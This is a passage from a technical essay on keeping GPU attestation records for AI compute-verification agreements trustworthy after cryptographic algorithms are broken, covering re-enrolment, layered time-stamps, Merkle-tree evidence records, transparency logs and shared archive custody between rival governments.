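| No new key, and the firmware check has failed too | Treat as unverifiable, unless the factory stored a shared secret |
| Missing, or the holder refuses access | Treat as unverifiable |

If a GPU checks its firmware with 3,072-bit RSA and attests with P-384, a quantum computer would probably break P-384 first. Until a larger machine could break the RSA keys, an inspector could still load firmware and rely on the chip's check of it. Nobody knows how long that period would last. If an ordinary computer broke both algorithms, the inspector would have no such period.

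At five minutes per chip, 50 inspectors could re-enrol 100,000 chips in about four weeks of working time, plus travel. It would make sense to start with the largest clusters, where hidden computation would matter most. A visit restores trust in a chip only from that day on, because inspectors can't establish what the chip did between when the algorithm was broken and when they visited. An agreement therefore needs a rule for that gap, such as a limit on how long it may last before the chips count as undeclared.

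Verifiers also have to decide how far back to doubt existing enrolments, because an attacker may have had the method for months before anyone announced it. They can test recent enrolments by inspecting a random sample of chips. If 1% of the new keys were forgeries, inspecting 300 chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A break may also be partial, making attacks possible but expensive, as might happen with P-256. Garrett faces this problem with TPMs, because most that are more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. He guesses that physically extracting a key from one costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If computing a P-256 private key costs more than that, physical extraction is still the cheapest way to attack a single device. By the same reasoning, a verifier that had already replaced the root could keep accepting individual chips for a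 while after an expensive attack appeared. But it would need to know the price of the attack, and Garrett says he has no idea what that is.

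## Can old attestation records stay believable after a break?

Moving a fleet to new algorithms does not protect the reports its chips have already signed. If someone breaks ECDSA P-384 in 2031, they can forge a report and date it 2027.

Once the signature scheme is broken, a holder who exceeded a limit in 2027 could replace the real reports with forged clean ones, and a rival government could forge reports of a violation. A holder could also disown a genuine report by calling it a forgery, which takes no technical skill because nobody could use the signature to refute the claim.

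The verifier's nonce can't show that a record was signed before the break. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, explain that to show a document was made after some moment, it has to include something nobody could have predicted earlier, and to show it was made before some moment, someone has to use it to cause an event that other people can observe. A nonce meets only the first requirement, so a forger in 2031 can look up a nonce from 2027 and sign it.

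### Time-stamps on top of time-stamps

A time-stamping authority supplies the missing evidence. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, define the usual protocol, known as RFC 3161:

1. The archive hashes a record and sends the hash to the authority.
2. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result with a key it uses for nothing else, and returns it.
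3. The archive checks that the time-stamp covers the right hash and stores it with the record.

The authority never sees the record itself. Adams and colleagues advise getting the time-stamp within minutes or hours of the signature.

A time-stamp is also a signature, so it has the same weakness. Anyone who breaks the authority's algorithm can issue time-stamps with old dates. The remedy is to stamp the record again under a sound algorithm, together with its old time-stamp, before the old algorithm fails. *Renewing cryptographic timestamps* traces the idea to a 1991 paper by Haber and Stornetta, and a summary from DIMACS, a research centre at Rutgers University, gives the argument for why it works. Let x be a report that a chip signed with P-384 in 2027:

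- c₁ = time-stamp on x, made in 2027 with ML-DSA
- c₂ = time-stamp on x and c₁ together, made in 2033 with SLH-DSA

Suppose P-384 fails in 2031, ML-DSA fails in 2035, and a dispute arises in 2040. An inspector can reason backwards. SLH-DSA is still sound, so x and c₁ existed in 2033. ML-DSA was sound then, so c₁ is genuine and x existed in 2027. P-384 was sound in 2027, so the chip signed x. A forger in 2040 can fake x and c₁ but can't get an SLH-DSA time-stamp dated 2033.

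The order of events matters. If someone had secretly broken ML-DSA in 2032, c₂ would show only that x existed by 2033. P-384 had already failed by then, so x could be a forgery.

### One root for 876 million reports

If 100,000 chips report every hour for a year, they produce 100,000 × 24 × 365 = 876 million reports, but the authority doesn't have to stamp each one. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) sets out a standard format, RFC 4998, for data that people may have to keep for 30 years or more. The archive hashes every record and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, the structure that LMS uses for its one-time keys, and the authority then stamps only the root.

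A tree with 30 levels can hold 2^30 records, or about 1.07 billion. To prove that a report is in the tree, the archive supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, as an LMS signature does. With SHA-384, this proof takes 30 hashes of 48 bytes each, or 1,440 bytes.

Waiting until December to build the tree would leave January's reports unstamped for most of a year. The archive could instead build a tree every hour, with 17 levels for 100,000 reports, and have the root stamped immediately. At the end of the year it would put the 8,760 hourly roots into a second tree with 14 levels. A proof would then take 31 hashes, 48 bytes more than with a single yearly tree.

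The reports aren't large either. Even if each contains an ML-DSA-87 signature and 64 measurements of 48 bytes, a year's worth comes to about 6.7 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. The archive also has to timestamp and keep the chips' certificates, the revocation lists and the reference values for approved firmware. Without them, an inspector in 2040 could confirm that a report was old but not that the chip was genuine or its firmware acceptable.

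### Publishing the root

A dishonest authority could still backdate a time-stamp as a favour to a government. If the archive also publishes each root widely, nobody can change it later without altering other people's copies. The time-stamping company Surety did this from 1995 by printing a hash in *The New York Times* every week. The date of a printed hash doesn't depend on a signature, so it can still be trusted even if every signature scheme is broken.

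Transparency logs do much the same online. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs of website certificates, which anyone can inspect for certificates that an authority shouldn't have issued. Each log is a Merkle tree that only grows. Besides proving that an entry is present, a log can prove that its current tree still contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order. This second proof takes at most 31 hashes for a log of 876 million entries. An observer who kept last month's root can therefore detect a deletion without downloading the log.

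A dishonest log can show different people different trees, each consistent with itself. Laurie and colleagues say that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The problem is easier to manage under a treaty than on the web, because a few governments can compare 48-byte roots every day.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026) extends the approach to signed statements of any kind. The standard requires the log to verify the issuer's signature before registering a statement, so the log's receipt is evidence that the signature was valid at the time. An issuer can register a hash in place of a sensitive document, and can register the same statement with several independent logs. Microsoft documents a service that works this way.

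But certificate logs weren't designed to outlive their algorithms. Laurie and colleagues say that a log can't change its hash function or signature scheme partway through its life. Its operator has to freeze it and start another. Certificates expire, so only the current ones need to move to the new log. Attestation records may have to last for decades, so a new attestation log would have to cover everything in the old one.

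### When the hash function weakens

Gondrom and colleagues give separate procedures for replacing a signature scheme and replacing a hash function. If only the authority's signature scheme is weakening, the archive hashes the old time-stamp and has the result stamped, without needing to access the records.

If the hash function that built the tree is weakening, the archive has to read every record again. For each record d with earlier evidence E (its old proofs and time-stamps), it uses the new hash function H to compute

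new leaf = H(H(d) ‖ H(E))

It then builds a new tree from these leaves and has the root timestamped. At a gigabyte a second, a server would process one year's reports in about two hours and 15 years' worth in 28 hours. The open-source Bouncy Castle library supports both kinds of renewal, as documented in *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*.

Quantum computers are unlikely to force this on an archive that uses SHA-384. To insert a false report under an existing root, a forger needs one whose hash matches a hash already in the tree. Grover's algorithm takes about 2^192 steps to match a particular hash. Matching any one of the 876 million reports is about 30,000 times faster, but still takes roughly 2^177 steps.

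Collisions, which are pairs of files with the same hash, take less work to find, and a holder could prepare one in advance. The holder would make one innocent file and one incriminating file, have their shared hash stamped, and later produce whichever file was more convenient. Finding a SHA-384 collision takes about 2^192 steps on an ordinary computer. The best-known quantum method takes about 2^128 steps, but it also needs memory for a similar number of values, which nobody could build.

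A hash function must therefore resist collisions on the day of the time-stamp. After that, until the archive re-hashes its records, it only has to prevent attackers from finding a different record with the same hash as an existing one. A new collision attack doesn't endanger honestly created records that are already in a tree, but the archive should still switch functions straight away.

A mathematical attack on SHA-384 is the more realistic danger, and no one can predict when one might come. With SHA-1, 12 years passed between the first serious weakness in 2005 and the first published collision in 2017. But an algorithm may turn out to have been weak before the public knew, so Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two sets of evidence, with different hash functions and with authorities that use different signature schemes. Rival governments could build one tree with SHA-384 and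 another with China's SM3. SM3 hashes are 32 bytes long, so the second proof would add only 960 bytes.

Under workload verification, a report may contain a hash of a model's weights at some point in training. Re-hashing the report doesn't renew the hash inside it. To renew that hash, someone has to keep the weights and hash them with the new function while the old one is still secure enough to confirm that they are the same weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, so 100 snapshots would fill 200 terabytes, about 30 times as much as a year of reports from the whole fleet. The developer would probably insist on storing the snapshots itself, and a developer that had cheated would have a motive to lose them.

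### What a dated record can't show

A time-stamp shows that a record existed by a certain date, not that it was true. If a chip ran forged firmware in 2027 and reported false measurements, the archive will preserve the false report. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about their logs, and add that issuers can register some statements and withhold others. Omissions are at least visible when chips report hourly. If a chip has 8,000 reports for the year instead of 8,760, then 760 are missing, but the archive doesn't show whether the cause was a power cut or a hidden training run.

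If nobody time-stamped a record before the break, cryptography can no longer show that it is genuine. A time-stamp added in 2032 to a report from 2027 shows only that the report existed in 2032, when anyone who had broken P-384 could have forged it. Other evidence might still settle a dispute, such as matching copies that both governments had held since 2027.

If a break is kept secret, it is hard to tell which reports were stamped before it. Suppose P-384's failure becomes public in 2031, but it later emerges that one government had been able to forge signatures since 2029. Reports first stamped in 2028 are still good, but those first stamped in 2030 become doubtful. Prompt stamping limits the loss to reports made after the real break, but the parties may never agree on when that was. Birkholz and colleagues suggest rolling a log back to a point before its signing key was compromised, which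 also assumes that someone knows the date.

### Who would keep the archive?

Neither side of an agreement could be trusted to run the only archive, since it could leave out records, delay time-stamps or invent old ones. A workable arrangement might have three logs, one run by each government and one by a neutral body, with the verifier sending every hourly root to all three. If a record needed time-stamps from all three logs, all three operators would have to conspire to backdate it, but either government could make the other's evidence unusable by refusing to time-stamp it. Accepting any two time-stamps would prevent this, but one government and a corrupt neutral body could then backdate records together. Publishing the roots would make that much harder.

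Someone also has to decide when to renew the time-stamps. Gondrom and colleagues make the archive's operator or the data's owner responsible for watching for weakening algorithms. Rival governments might disagree about whether an algorithm is weak, especially if one of them has secretly broken it. A fixed schedule, such as a new time-stamp every two years, would avoid that dispute with very little extra work.

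Companies won't want a rival government to store their reports. Plain hashes could still reveal the reports, because someone who knew the nonce and the likely firmware could hash each possible report until one matched. *ELSA* (2018), a design for storing large sets of confidential data, splits the data among several storage servers so that no single one can read it, and sends only commitments to a separate evidence service. A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it, and the kind used here hides the data even from someone with unlimited computing power. The evidence service can renew time-stamps for decades without seeing the reports. However, it holds no copy of them, so an agreement would need a rule for reports that the storage servers lose.

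It is unclear whether any compute-verification proposal provides for such an archive. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes signed measurements of computing work and mentions "training transcripts", which are saved snapshots of a model's weights. An archive would hold both kinds of record. But the paper doesn't list keeping signed measurements believable for decades among its open questions for verifying training and inference, which are about choosing metrics, resisting evasion, working across many GPUs and checking datasets.

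A time-stamped archive could be ready long before more ambitious mechanisms such as on-chip metering of computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Time-stamping uses existing standards and software, so whoever holds the signed measurements that NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool collects could start stamping an hourly root without changing any chips.
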